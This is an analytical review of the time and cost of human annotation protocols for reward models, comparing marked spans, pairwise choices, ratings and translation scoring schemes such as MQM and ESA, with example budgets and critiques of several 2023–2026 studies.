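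## Language-model studies that time the labels and train on them

Two studies of question answering measured both how long labeling took and how well a language model performed after training on the labels. In the older study, *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers judged answers that a small language model had written from Wikipedia passages, so each answer could be checked against a source.

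### One marked answer or four compared answers

In the marking task, a worker saw one answer and marked every span that was irrelevant, repetitive, incoherent, false or unsupported by the passages. The worker also listed the passage sentences whose content the answer left out, then rewrote the answer to fix all of these problems. In the comparison task, workers from the same group saw four answers to one question and, for each of the six pairs, chose the better answer or called a tie. They had to consider all the errors they could find but did not mark them.

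Marking errors in one answer and comparing four answers each took about six minutes per question, at the same pay. Wu and colleagues conclude that detailed feedback costs no more than preferences. That holds per question, but marking took about six minutes per answer, compared with about a minute and a half for the comparison task.

For two answers, the difference in time between marking and comparing shrinks as more of the six minutes goes to reading the question and passages, which workers do only once. Suppose that reading took three minutes (an invented figure). Each marked answer then takes another three minutes and each compared answer 45 seconds, so marking two answers takes 9 minutes and comparing them takes 4.5. If the reading took five minutes, the totals would be 7 and 5.5 minutes.

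Some of the marking time also went into the rewritten answers, which a project that only wants error marks could leave out.

Workers labelled answers to the same 2,853 training questions in both formats, which comes to about 285 hours of work for each. The two sets of labels therefore took equal time to collect, which makes the comparison between the trained models fair in that respect.

Two workers marked the same answer for each of 300 questions. They agreed on whether a part of a sentence was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent 83% of the time, on whether a sentence contained a factual error 92% of the time, and on whether the answer was complete 85% of the time. None of these figures corrects for chance. Workers called 75% of answers incomplete, so two people guessing "incomplete" at that rate would agree 62.5% of the time. The 85% agreement therefore corresponds to a kappa of about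 0.6. Wu and colleagues state that agreement was lower for pairwise choices, but they give percentages only for the marks.

The factual labels are incomplete, which matters for fidelity, because workers did not check facts in text they had already marked as irrelevant or repetitive. Such text made up 76% of all error spans. A sentence that was both false and off topic therefore counted only as off topic. MQM instead gives an accuracy error precedence over an equally severe fluency error.

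### What the reward models learned

Wu and colleagues trained one reward model for each type of error and one on overall preferences. The last column below gives the accuracy of always guessing the more common answer, assuming the test data had the same mix of answers as the training data.

| Label | Training examples | Accuracy | Constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | 15,438 parts of sentences | 69.6% | 52% |
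| Factual error | 5,011 sentences | 77.8% | 68% |
| More complete answer | 6,821 pairs | 70.9% | 50% |
| Better answer overall | 14,981 pairs | 57.2% | 50% |

The model trained on overall preferences barely beat chance, although it had more than twice as many pairs as the completeness model. Wu and colleagues see this as support for their view that overall judgments are more ambiguous and subjective.

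The comparison is uneven, however, because each model was tested on its own kind of label, and no person compared the answers in the completeness pairs. Instead, a program found the passage sentences that a worker's corrected answer drew on and ranked new answers by how well they covered those sentences. Labels from a fixed rule are more consistent than human choices and so easier to predict. The 70.9% shows that corrections can be turned into usable pairs, but it does not show that people would agree that well if asked which answer is more complete.

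Reinforcement learning then adjusted a language model to produce answers with higher reward scores. One version used the three error-specific reward models and the other used the overall one. Workers compared the two versions' answers to 200 test questions.

| Question put to workers | Error-specific rewards better | Tie | Overall reward better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer is more complete? | 19.5% | 71.0% | 9.5% |
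| Which answer is better overall? | 30.5% | 45.0% | 24.5% |

The completeness result is fairly solid. It corresponds to 39 wins and 19 losses, a split that would arise by chance about 1% of the time if the models were equally good. The overall result, 61 wins to 49, would arise by chance about 30% of the time. Still, the model trained on overall preferences did not win the overall comparison.

Workers also found fewer factual errors and less irrelevant text in answers from the model trained with error-specific rewards. Training on overall preferences also reduced factual errors, but it made answers more irrelevant or repetitive than before reinforcement learning.

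Separate reward models also let a developer change the balance between qualities without collecting new labels, which a single overall reward does not allow. When Wu and colleagues lowered the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2, the share of sentences that the factual reward model predicted to be error-free rose from 76% to 86%, but the share of text predicted to be relevant fell from 64% to 43% and answers became almost 50% longer. When they removed the factual reward entirely, the model tended to answer without using the passages and invented many facts.

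The models were tiny by current standards, and the answers were short (the human-written ones average about 65 words). The experiment is best read as an early demonstration that the same annotation hours can produce a better model when the labels separate fidelity from relevance.

### A choice with and without marked spans

The cost comparison changes when answers are longer. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators judged pairs of long answers to deliberately difficult questions about restaurant reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and research papers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote both answers in each pair, with the source document in its prompt.

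Annotators highlighted spans they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and then chose the better answer and briefly explained their choice. The full procedure took 455 seconds per pair, 36 seconds (9%) more than the 419 seconds for a simple choice.

CH-Wang and colleagues attribute the small difference to the difficulty of choosing between the answers. An annotator has to read a hard question and two long answers and work out what is wrong with each, whether or not they have to record it.

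That is plausible, but 36 seconds is very little time to mark an average of 10.4 spans per pair of answers (5.2 per answer) and tick 3.8 reasons for each span. If marking didn't change how long the choice took, each span took 3.5 seconds, including the time to pick nearly four reasons from a list of about twenty. Annotators may have chosen faster after marking the spans. The two times may also come from different conditions, because CH-Wang and colleagues don't explain in their section on timing who made the simple choices or whether those people had seen the answers before. If each span took a more believable ten seconds and marking saved no time on the choice, marking would add 25%.

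The 1,448 highlights were also broad, averaging 79 words each and covering about 115,000 words in total. Highlighting a whole paragraph is quicker than finding the one wrong word in it, but it locates the error less precisely.

All four annotators judged the same 100 items. They agreed moderately on which answer was better (Fleiss' kappa of 0.47) but hardly at all on exact spans and reasons. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that annotators could mark different flaws without actively disagreeing, because nobody had to mark every flaw and an annotator might fully endorse a mark that only a colleague had made. The researchers treat the variation as information about the range of human preferences.

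That position is reasonable for improving answers, but fidelity labels have to identify correct text as well as errors. If marking is optional, an unmarked sentence may be accurate, or the annotator may have objected to something else instead. The list of reasons includes several fidelity errors, such as false statements and misrepresentations of the source, so the marks can supply examples of unfaithful text, but counting them would be a poor way to score how faithful an answer is.

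### Training on rewritten answers

CH-Wang and colleagues gave the marks and reasons back to Llama, which rewrote one disliked span at a time. They paired each new version of the answer with the version before it, treating the new one as preferred, and trained Llama directly on these pairs instead of training a reward model on the marks.

To compare the results, four people made 263 pairwise judgments of answers to 40 new questions. The researchers converted the judgments into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A 400-point Elo lead corresponds to ten-to-one odds of winning.

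| Training data | Pairs | Elo, human judges | 95% interval for the gap to the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 1383 | −305 to −71 |
| Human choices between two answers | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 |
| Original answer and first edit | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 |
| Original answer and full rewrite | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 |
| Successive edits, reduced sample | 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 |
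| Successive edits, all | 1,303 | 1634 | – |

The best model leads the one trained on human choices by 169 points, so human judges would prefer its answer about 73% of the time. The interval runs from 4 to 247 points, or from 51% to 81%. An automatic judge that made far more comparisons (2,898) put the gap at 253 points, with a narrower interval of 207 to 291. It is therefore reasonably certain that the best model is ahead, although the human judgments alone barely establish this.

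CH-Wang and colleagues list 277 pairs for the model trained on pairwise choices, but it is hard to see where that number comes from. They report annotating 277 answers, which would normally give about 139 pairs if judged two at a time.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the human marks. The model trained on choices learned only from ordinary Llama answers, while the others learned from answers that Llama had revised. Llama might have improved its answers almost as much if someone had just asked it to revise them, or if another language model had supplied the criticism. CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tried machine feedback. Without that test, the experiment supports the combination of marking and rewriting, but it can't show how much the 36 seconds of human work contributed.

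### More than nine times as many pairs

According to the study, the full procedure produces training pairs more than nine times as fast as a plain choice. A plain choice takes 419 seconds and gives one pair. The full procedure takes 455 seconds and gives an average of 10.4 pairs, one from the choice and 4.7 from rewrites of each of the two answers, which works out to 44 seconds per pair.

Only one of the 10.4 pairs comes from a human comparison, and CH-Wang and colleagues did not use it to train their best model. For the others, a person said what was wrong and Llama produced a new version, which the method assumes is better. The researchers concede that an edit may not improve the answer at every step, because a half-revised answer can be inconsistent in style or purpose. If only comparisons made by a person are counted, the full procedure yields 7.9 pairs per hour and the plain choice yields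 8.6.

The study's results also show that the number of pairs is a bad measure of value. Using all 1,303 successive edits gave a rating of 1634, while using a sample of 277 gave 1620, a difference well within the noise.

CH-Wang and colleagues caution against simply counting pairs. The appropriate measure of their method is a gain of 169 points for 9% more annotation time, from 1465 for the model trained without human marks to 1634. They suggest using the improvement from 1612 to 1634 instead, but the model that scored 1612 learned from full rewrites, which need the same marks. The 169-point gain has a wide interval, and the question about machine revision remains open.

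### Why marking seems so much cheaper here

In translation, marking errors took 2.5 to 3 times as long as a plain choice. Most of the gap between that ratio and the 9% overhead comes from the time that both tasks share.

The earlier estimates for a pair of translations were 30 to 39 seconds for a choice and 76 to 118 seconds for marking, so marking added 46 to 79 seconds. For the long answers, it added 36 seconds. The added work was similar, but the long answers took much more reading. Even if marking had added 79 seconds to the 419-second choice, the overhead would have been only 19%.

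Text length therefore explains much of the difference, but only if the number of marks doesn't grow with the text, which depends on the instructions. CH-Wang and colleagues asked annotators to highlight what they would point out to someone else so that the other person could check it quickly, whereas translation raters look for every error. When raters mark every error, a text ten times as long takes roughly ten times as much reading and ten times as much marking, so the ratio should stay about the same.

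The older question-answering study supports this explanation. Wu and colleagues asked workers to mark every error, give evidence from the passages and supply a corrected answer, which took six minutes for one short answer. Annotators of the long answers needed less than four minutes per answer, including a share of the time spent choosing between answers.

Rater training is a weaker explanation. The professional translators in the side-by-side experiment used every format, so their skill affected both sides of the ratio. Training could still raise the ratio if it teaches people to search more thoroughly when marking errors than when picking a winner. Neither question-answering study varied the raters' training, so neither can measure this effect.

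Developers can probably collect examples of unfaithful text in long answers for modestly more than the cost of pairwise preference labels. If they also need to know that the unmarked text is faithful, they should expect to pay annotators to search the answers thoroughly.

### Ratings and choices from the same annotators

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared ratings and pairwise preferences, both simpler than marked spans, as labels for training reward models. For each prompt, annotators saw two chatbot answers and rated each on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better answer, said whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and wrote a justification. They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid.

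The same people judged the same answers in both formats, which removes most of the usual reasons two datasets differ. The study matched the data but not the time spent on each kind of label.

Three to five annotators judged each pair, and their raw choices had a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.489. This version of Cohen's kappa penalises large disagreements more. The researchers kept the three most similar judgments for each pair, dropped pairs on which even those were far apart, and dropped another 22% whose average was close to zero. Kappa rose to 0.878, as expected after removing disagreements. The final set had 7,118 pairs from about 10,000 prompts, so each remaining label took roughly four to seven human choices.

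The filtering improved the reward model. Its accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts with a known better answer, was 93.7% with the filtered data, 92.7% when the researchers kept the pairs with wide disagreement, and 92.3% when they also used every annotator's judgment instead of the three closest.

All the models below started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

| Labels used for training | RewardBench accuracy |
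|---|---|
| Ratings on all five attributes | 92.4% |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0% |
| Choices, ignoring strength | 91.5% |
| Choices, weighted by strength | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness ratings, then the ratings converted to pairs | 92.9% |
| Helpfulness ratings, then choices weighted by strength | 93.7% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the labels. The gap between 92.7% and 93.0% is too small to favor either format. With fewer than 3,000 test prompts, sampling error alone is about one percentage point, and the researchers also used RewardBench scores to choose among saved versions of each model.

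The most interesting result for fidelity is in the first row, where a reward model that predicts five separate attributes, including correctness, did almost as well as one that predicts helpfulness alone. Keeping correctness separate therefore reduced overall accuracy little, if at all. RewardBench doesn't measure whether the correctness score tracks correctness or a general impression of quality. Hosking and colleagues' raters let one quality influence their ratings of another even when each had its own box, and a model trained on such ratings would reproduce the same effect.

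The choices captured differences that the ratings missed. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale is too coarse to record such differences, and converting the ratings to pairs can't recover them. The last two rows of the table also suggest this, since real choices improved on the helpfulness model and converted ratings did not.

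The difference was larger when the researchers trained a chatbot directly on the pairs. On AlpacaEval, an automatic comparison with answers from a GPT-4 model, the chatbot trained on real choices scored 40.4 and the one trained on converted ratings scored 32.6. The starting model had scored 38.1, so training on converted ratings lowered its score. AlpacaEval's judge gives an overall preference, which favours labels that record overall preferences.

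### Strength of preference as a clue to correctness

The HelpSteer2 guidelines include an unusual rule to stop polish from outweighing accuracy. Annotators had to prioritise instruction following, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity, and settle conflicts in favour of the higher priority. In the earlier formula $aF + bP$, this rule is meant to make $a$ so large that $P$ matters only when $F$ is equal.

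The strength labels also give some information about why annotators preferred an answer, without further annotation. Annotators were supposed to choose "slightly better" only when the answers did not differ in correctness or instruction following. If they complied, every "slightly better" label reflects some other difference. "Much better" is less informative because it covers both a correct answer against a wrong one and a major difference in readability.

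The same annotators also rated correctness, so before relying on the rule, a developer could check whether annotators followed it by measuring how often slight preferences coincide with equal correctness ratings.

The study also tested two ways to use strength in training. Let $P$ be the probability that the reward model gives to the human choice, and $m$ the strength, from 1 to 3. Ordinary training minimises $-\log P$. The weighted version minimises $-m\log P$, so a "much better" pair counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one. Weighting raised accuracy from 91.5% to 92.7%. The second method requires the winner's score to exceed the loser's by a margin that grows with $m$, and it left accuracy at 91.5%.

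Written justifications, which averaged about 100 words, took annotators extra work but did not improve the trained model. A model trained to write a justification before naming the better answer scored 88.1%, while the same kind of model trained only to name the better answer scored 90.0%. The justifications have other uses, such as checking why annotators chose as they did. A language model classified 61.4% of them as discussing correctness or completeness, and only 5.9% as discussing stylistic traits such as friendliness.

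### Pairs derived from translation scores

Translation researchers can turn their years of DA and MQM scores into preference pairs without any new annotation. *ReMedy* (Tan and Monz, 2025) paired translations of the same source sentence from earlier WMT campaigns and treated the higher-scored one as the winner. Ten scored translations of a sentence can give up to 45 pairs.

Tan and Monz required very different score gaps to form a training pair, which reflects how differently DA and MQM record quality. For DA, the gap had to be at least 25 points out of 100, because smaller gaps are commonly taken to mean equal quality, so two translations scored 80 and 60 would not form a pair. For MQM, the threshold was 0.1 on a 25-point scale. This is the penalty for one minor punctuation error, so a single such error could be enough to form a pair.

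They then trained a reward model on the pairs and compared it with COMET-22-DA, an existing model of the same size and type trained to predict the scores directly.

| Agreement with MQM ratings, WMT 2022 | Trained to predict scores | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Order of translation systems | 82.8% | 85.8% |
| Order of single translations | 54.5% | 55.4% |

The study's text gives the gain for systems as 2.6 points, though the figures in its table differ by 3.0. For single translations, which matter more for a reward model, the gain was under a point. On a second test set with DA ratings, both gains were 0.2 points. Tan and Monz argue that pairs are a more robust training signal than noisy absolute scores. Their results give this some support, but they compared their model with a published one rather than training both on identical data, so some of the gain may come from other differences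 in the data or training.

Training details can matter more than the format of the labels. With a larger base model, training on pairs alone produced scores that drifted steadily upwards, since only the gaps between scores affect the result. Penalising extreme scores raised average accuracy from 65.9% to 72.9%, a bigger improvement than any switch between scores and pairs in either study. Adding the human score gap as a margin then lowered the average to 72.5%. A margin did not help in the HelpSteer2 experiment either, so planning to use one is not a good reason to pay raters for strength labels.

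The largest ReMedy model was also tested directly on fidelity, using pairs of translations in which one contains a known type of error. It ranked the correct translation first in about 93% of pairs with an omission, 86% with a mistranslation and 75% with an addition. The figures for COMET-22, an ensemble trained to predict scores, were about 91%, 79% and 67%. Both did worst on additions of unsupported content. ReMedy's advantage may simply reflect its much larger base model.

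Tan and Monz used their model to select training examples for a translation system, in place of XCOMET, another model trained to predict scores. Every automatic measure improved, mostly by less than half a point, though BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a human translation, rose by 1.2 to 1.4 points. They did not have people judge the results.

Pairs built from total MQM scores still combine accuracy with fluency, so the conversion discards the error categories, which are expensive to annotate. For example, if one translation has a single minor accuracy error and another has three minor fluency errors, the first wins on the total score (−1 to −3), but the second wins on accuracy alone (0 to −1). A developer who already has MQM labels could build both kinds of pair and train a fidelity model alongside an overall one.

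### Asking about one quality at a time

Asking two questions about each pair, one about faithfulness and one about overall quality, may be a faster way to get separate labels. Assuming the second answer takes ten seconds, it would add about 2% to a 419-second choice between long answers and 26 to 33% to the time taken to choose between two short translations.

The evaluation by Wu and colleagues comes close to this design because workers compared the same two models' answers on completeness and overall. On completeness, 29% of comparisons produced a winner, while 55% produced an overall winner. At those rates, a project would need about 3.4 comparisons to get one winner on completeness and about 1.8 to get one overall. The two models had the same starting point and training questions, so their answers were probably more alike than those a developer would choose to collect.

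A narrower question may therefore be quick to answer but still expensive per decided label. It could also be more reliable if Wu and colleagues are right that concrete criteria improve agreement. However, their agreement figures come from marking single answers, and they did not report times for the completeness question.

The order of the questions could also matter. The HelpSteer2 annotators rated each answer before choosing between them, and the strength of their preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. Some of that agreement may come from annotators making their choices fit the ratings they had just entered. Asking about faithfulness first would at least prevent raters from adjusting their answer to fit an overall verdict they had already given.

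Ties on faithfulness are still useful if the rater also names an overall winner. In the evaluation by Wu and colleagues, if both questions covered the same 200 examples, at least 26% of comparisons must have had an overall winner but tied on completeness, so those answers won for some other reason.

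## What each protocol costs at reward-model scale

Reward models can train on millions of preference pairs, but people label only a small share of them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives unusually full details of the cost of this labeling. The team trained a family of reward models on 26 million pairs of chatbot answers selected from 40 million public pairs. Fewer than 20 trained annotators worked on the project over about nine months. Each human label took 10 seconds to 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70.

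The team produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, or roughly 78,000 to 117,000 over 39 weeks, at a total cost between $8,000 and $82,000. A company might have to pay more, because some of the researchers labelled pairs without pay.

The prices are also hard to match to the times. Ten cents for ten seconds is $36 an hour, while 70 cents for five minutes is $8.40 an hour. The price range is enough to show that a human label cost well under a dollar, but not to work out what the annotators earned.

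### Human labels and machine labels

People labelled pairs under strict rules in the first stage of the project. The researchers used these labels to find the reward model's mistakes and to give language models examples to follow when labelling further pairs. In the second stage, language models and reward models sorted the remaining millions of pairs without human labelling. At the weekly rates above, human labels amount to less than half a percent of the final 26 million pairs. Liu and colleagues say that people fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, an upper limit well above what the weekly output implies.

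In the study, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on only 290,000 pairs beat the best previous open reward model, which had 70 billion. Those pairs were 1.8% of an earlier collection of 16 million. Machines had done most of the labelling and filtering for that collection, so the result doesn't show that 290,000 human labels are enough, or that the project paid for that many. At 50 cents each, 290,000 human labels would have cost $145,000.

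After eight rounds of the first stage, however, a reward model trained with human guidance had an average benchmark score of 83.0, compared with 74.5 for one trained on data that only machines had filtered and corrected.

How people labelled the pairs made a big difference too. Starting from a reward model that scored 71.0, the researchers tested three ways of working:

| What annotators had | Gain in average score |
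|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 0.4 |
| Also notes on what a good answer to that prompt needs | 1.1 |
| Also search engines and language models for checking | 3.2 |

Annotators worked on a different set of pairs in each version, and the sets differed by up to 0.6 points in how well they trained a reward model, so the 0.4-point gain from plain choices could be noise. Checking facts and running code must have taken longer, but the researchers don't give separate times, so it is unclear which version gave the most improvement per hour.

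Careful checking may also have made the reward models favor substance over style. On the hard section of the RM-Bench benchmark, where the wrong answer is better presented than the right one, the 8-billion-parameter model chose the right answer 86.5% of the time, compared with 54.0% for the earlier 70-billion-parameter model. Annotators who check the facts give fidelity a larger weight $a$ in the formula $aF + bP$.

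That is an alternative to separate fidelity labels if a developer only needs the reward model to prefer correct answers. But the model still gives a single score, so the developer can't change the balance between fidelity and polish later. RM-Bench covers chat, mathematics, code and safety, where a search or a test run can often show which answer is correct, while checking a translation requires someone who reads both languages.

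Liu and colleagues offer a sample budget of $50,000, with 50 cents for a human label, 5 cents for a label from a language model guided by human examples, and 1 cent for a pair that machines filter in bulk. They suggest 50,000 human labels, 500,000 guided machine labels and several million filtered pairs. The first two items alone would cost $50,000, and three million filtered pairs would add $30,000. The plan would fit the budget with smaller quantities. For example, cutting the guided labels to 200,000 would leave $15,000, enough for 1.5 million filtered pairs.

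### Time and pay for a single choice

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides better timings for choices between chatbot answers. Its 32 professional annotators made 4,200 judgments on conversations of three to five turns. They chose the more helpful of two replies or, in a separate task, the more harmless, and could call a tie. A judgment took 57 seconds on average for helpfulness (median 47) and 56 seconds for harmlessness (median 48).

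The researchers removed pauses of more than 30 seconds as idle time. The actual working time may be somewhat longer, because an annotator who reads a long reply without touching the mouse could look idle. At an assumed $30 an hour, 56 seconds costs 47 cents, which is within the price range for Skywork-Reward-V2.

Annotators then watched a replay of their work and explained their decisions aloud, which took another 4.6 to 5.1 minutes per item. Their explanations could show whether they chose a reply for its content or its style, but the extra time brings the cost to about $3 per judgment, far more than a direct question about faithfulness would cost.

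Pay is harder to establish than time. Kocmi and colleagues paid their ESA raters a standard commercial translator's wage and their MQM experts twice that. Popov and colleagues paid average professional rates. Neither study states the amounts, and translators' pay varies by country and language.

The following budgets therefore assume $30 an hour for ordinary raters and $60 for experts. They also list the hours, so that anyone with a real quote can substitute those rates. If a project needs doctors or lawyers who charge $120 an hour, every cost calculated at $60 doubles.

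### A budget for 100,000 pairs of translations

Suppose a developer wants labels for 100,000 pairs of translations, with one rater per pair. In the German experiment, an MQM annotation took 49 seconds by the average of raters' medians. The calculation for MQM is then:

1. Two translations take 2 × 49 = 98 seconds.
2. All the pairs take 100,000 × 98 = 9.8 million seconds, or about 2,700 hours.
3. At $60 an hour, the project costs about $163,000, or $1.63 per pair.

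In the same experiment, one ESA annotation took 34 seconds, so two take 68 seconds. In Song and colleagues' experiment, a pairwise choice took about 0.8 times as long as one MQM annotation, and side-by-side MQM took 2.4 times as long as one. At those ratios, a pair takes about 39 seconds by choice and 118 seconds by side-by-side MQM. RATE took the Russian experts a median of 6.31 minutes per translation.

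Some useful formats have no timings of their own, so the table uses estimates. These treat a choice about faithfulness as taking as long as an overall choice, and add ten seconds when raters answer both questions. For ESA with an accuracy flag, where raters also say whether each marked error changes the meaning, the estimate adds five seconds per flag and counts one error per translation. The range for contrastive ESA comes from the earlier estimate that it takes 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as a choice.

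| Protocol | Suitable raters | Hours | Cost at $30 an hour | Cost at $60 an hour | Separate fidelity label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall choice | Bilingual speakers | 1,100 | $33,000 | $65,000 | No |
| Faithfulness-only choice | Bilingual speakers tested on subtle errors | 1,100 | $33,000 | $65,000 | Yes, but only which output is better |
| Both choices | Bilingual speakers tested on subtle errors | 1,400 | $41,000 | $82,000 | Yes, but only which output is better |
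| Contrastive ESA | Translators or tested bilingual speakers | 1,400–1,600 | $42,000–$49,000 | $85,000–$98,000 | Partly |
| ESA | Translators or tested bilingual speakers | 1,900 | $57,000 | $113,000 | Partly |
| ESA with accuracy flag | Translators or tested bilingual speakers | 2,200 | $65,000 | $130,000 | Yes |
| MQM | Trained MQM raters | 2,700 | $82,000 | $163,000 | Yes |
| Side-by-side MQM | Trained MQM raters | 3,300 | $98,000 | $196,000 | Yes |
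| RATE | Expert translators | 21,000 | $631,000 | $1,262,000 | Yes, as a direct score |

A faithfulness question is the fastest way to separate fidelity from polish. Asking it alongside the overall question adds about a quarter to the annotation time and keeps the overall preference. The accuracy flag takes longer but also shows where the meaning went wrong. The time it takes depends on the quality of the translations. With three errors per translation, the flags would take 30 seconds per pair instead of 10, bringing the total to 2,700 hours even if marking the extra errors took no time.

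Ties would raise the cost of each usable faithfulness choice. He et al. found that annotators rated 31% of comparisons as ties on helpfulness and 44% on harmlessness. If a third of the faithfulness choices were ties, 100,000 pairs would give about 67,000 labels that pick a winner, and each would cost 50% more.

Machine assistance changes these totals only slightly, since marking errors in advance saved between 2 and 12% of annotation time in the earlier studies.

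### How far the hours could be off

The budget combines timings from studies with different raters, texts and languages. Most of the underlying figures are also medians, which tend to be too low for a budget. The estimates are more useful for comparing protocols than for setting a contract price.

The low estimates below use the pooled medians from the German experiment, 38 seconds for MQM and 29 seconds for ESA. The high estimates use the 2.46 minutes that the in-house Russian raters took per ESA annotation, on the assumption that raters who work that carefully slow down by the same factor in every format.

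| Protocol | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall choice | 800 hours | 1,100 hours | 4,700 hours |
| ESA | 1,600 hours | 1,900 hours | 8,200 hours |
| MQM | 2,100 hours | 2,700 hours | 11,800 hours |
| Side-by-side MQM | 2,500 hours | 3,300 hours | 14,200 hours |

The central figures are probably too low. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) cites about 68 seconds per segment for English–Russian ESA at WMT 2025. At that speed, ESA would take 3,800 hours, twice the central estimate. A developer who can't run a pilot should at least double the central figures.

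The same study used RATE with 35 expert translators and 82 in-house raters. The experts took a median of 14 minutes per segment and the in-house raters took 5. Rating 100,000 pairs would take the experts about 47,000 hours if the 14 minutes cover one translation, or about 23,000 hours if they cover two translations on the same screen. The lower estimate is close to the RATE figure in the first table.

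### Three raters and larger datasets

Taking a majority vote, or an average that depends less on one person's standards, requires several raters per pair. The next table assumes three raters and the wage that seems most realistic for each protocol. The faithfulness choices are priced at the expert wage because the label is of little use if the rater misses subtle errors.

| Protocol and hourly wage | 10,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 1,000,000 pairs |
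|---|---|---|---|
| Overall choice, $30 | $9,800 | $98,000 | $980,000 |
| Faithfulness-only choice, $60 | $19,600 | $196,000 | $1.96 million |
| ESA, $30 | $17,000 | $170,000 | $1.7 million |
| ESA with accuracy flag, $30 | $19,500 | $195,000 | $1.95 million |
| MQM, $60 | $49,000 | $490,000 | $4.9 million |
| Side-by-side MQM, $60 | $58,800 | $588,000 | $5.9 million |
| RATE, $60 | $379,000 | $3.8 million | $38 million |

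For 10,000 pairs, even MQM with three professionals costs less than the upper estimate of what the human labels behind Skywork-Reward-V2 cost. For 100,000 pairs, that budget would cover ESA with an accuracy flag only if one rater judged each pair. For a million pairs, it would come to 8 cents per pair, too little for any format compared here.

That comparison is a little unfair to human annotation, because Liu and colleagues didn't pay people to label a million pairs either. A project may need only about 100,000 human labels if machines extend the training set to millions.

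Finding enough raters can be as difficult as paying them. Applying RATE once to 100,000 pairs would take the 13 experts who worked for Popov and colleagues about 1,600 hours each, or 40 full-time weeks. The 35 experts in *Beyond Prompts* would need 15 weeks for the same work, and about three years for a million pairs.

### The equivalent for speech

A set of 100,000 pairs of enhanced recordings has 200,000 clips. The laboratory P.835 test took about 30 seconds per clip, so rating each clip once would take 1,700 hours and cost $50,000 at $30 an hour. A single overall score takes half as long per clip, so the same set would take 830 hours and cost $25,000. Crowdworkers may accept lower pay, but the project also has to pay for their qualification tests and rejected submissions.

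One rating per clip could be enough to train a model. Five P.835 ratings per clip would cost $250,000 and still leave a wide margin of error for individual clips.

P.835's speech score separates damage to the voice from leftover noise, but it doesn't show whether the words are right. By the earlier estimate, adding a reference recording and a question about the words would raise the cost by 25 to 50%, to between $62,500 and $75,000 for one rating per clip. That question is essential for generative enhancers, which can produce clear speech with the wrong words.

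### Fidelity labels on a sample

A developer with 100,000 pairs could collect cheap overall choices for all of them and pay for fidelity labels on only 5% or 10% of them. The totals below include $33,000 for the overall choices, with one rater per pair.

| Fidelity labels on the sample | Total with a 5% sample | Total with a 10% sample |
|---|---|---|
| MQM, one professional | $41,000 | $49,000 |
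| Faithfulness choices, three professionals | $42,000 | $52,000 |
| RATE, one expert | $96,000 | $159,000 |

Applying MQM to a tenth of the pairs instead of all of them reduces the project's cost from $163,000 to $49,000. Sampling makes even RATE possible, although using it on 10% of the pairs costs nearly as much as using MQM on the full set.

The developer would train a fidelity scorer on the sample and apply it to the remaining pairs. Its score $f$ can also correct the reward model. If the reward model's score $r$ is roughly $aF + bP$, and the scorer measures fidelity with an error $e$, then

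$$r + c f = (a + c)F + bP + c e$$

where $c$ is a weight that the developer chooses. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 1. Setting $c$ to 2 makes fidelity count three times as much as polish, but it also doubles the scorer's error. A large correction therefore needs an accurate scorer.

Accuracy is the weak point of this design. A 5 to 10% sample contains 10,000 to 20,000 annotated translations, about as many as Wang, Arnoult and Kamran used to train their scoring models on human MQM marks. Those models could not rank near-perfect translations, so a fidelity scorer of that quality could detect serious mistranslations but would help little in choosing between two good translations. Newer base models might do better with the same data.

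Skywork-Reward-V2 provides the best evidence that a small human-labelled set can improve a much larger one. The researchers trained one reward model on human-verified labels only, then used it with another reward model to decide which existing labels to keep and which to reverse. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones. When two older reward models did the same job together, people agreed with only 71% and 60%.

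Those labels recorded overall preference, so the result may not hold for fidelity. The scorer can only learn about errors that raters noticed, and the sample has to include the kinds of errors found in the other 90 to 95% of pairs.

Before trusting the scorer, the developer should hold out perhaps 1,000 of the pairs with fidelity labels from training and use them to check whether the scorer picks the more faithful translation more often than the overall choices do. If the overall choices are right 75% of the time, as in the earlier theoretical example, the margin of error with 1,000 pairs is about 2.7 percentage points. An accuracy of 76% would not be enough to conclude that the scorer is better than the overall choices.

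The test should also give separate results for pairs in which the more faithful translation reads worse, because in the other pairs good style could reveal which translation is more faithful.

Because the results depend on a few thousand labels, spending a little more on checking the raters makes sense. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) study a scheme that pays raters a base wage, plus a bonus if they do well on planted questions with known answers. They conclude that these questions should have very certain answers and look like ordinary work. Adding 200 of them to a sample of 10,000 pairs would cost 2% more. Their theory suggests that extra checks help less than ordinary statistics would predict, because raters adjust their effort to the payment scheme.

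### Choosing which pairs to label

Some pairs are more useful for training than others, though random sampling is the simplest way to choose them. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) used a language model to generate eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts, giving 28 possible pairs per prompt. They compared labelling the pair with the smallest difference in predicted reward, the pair with the largest, and a random pair. Training on the pairs with the smallest difference worked best, followed by random pairs and then those with the largest difference.

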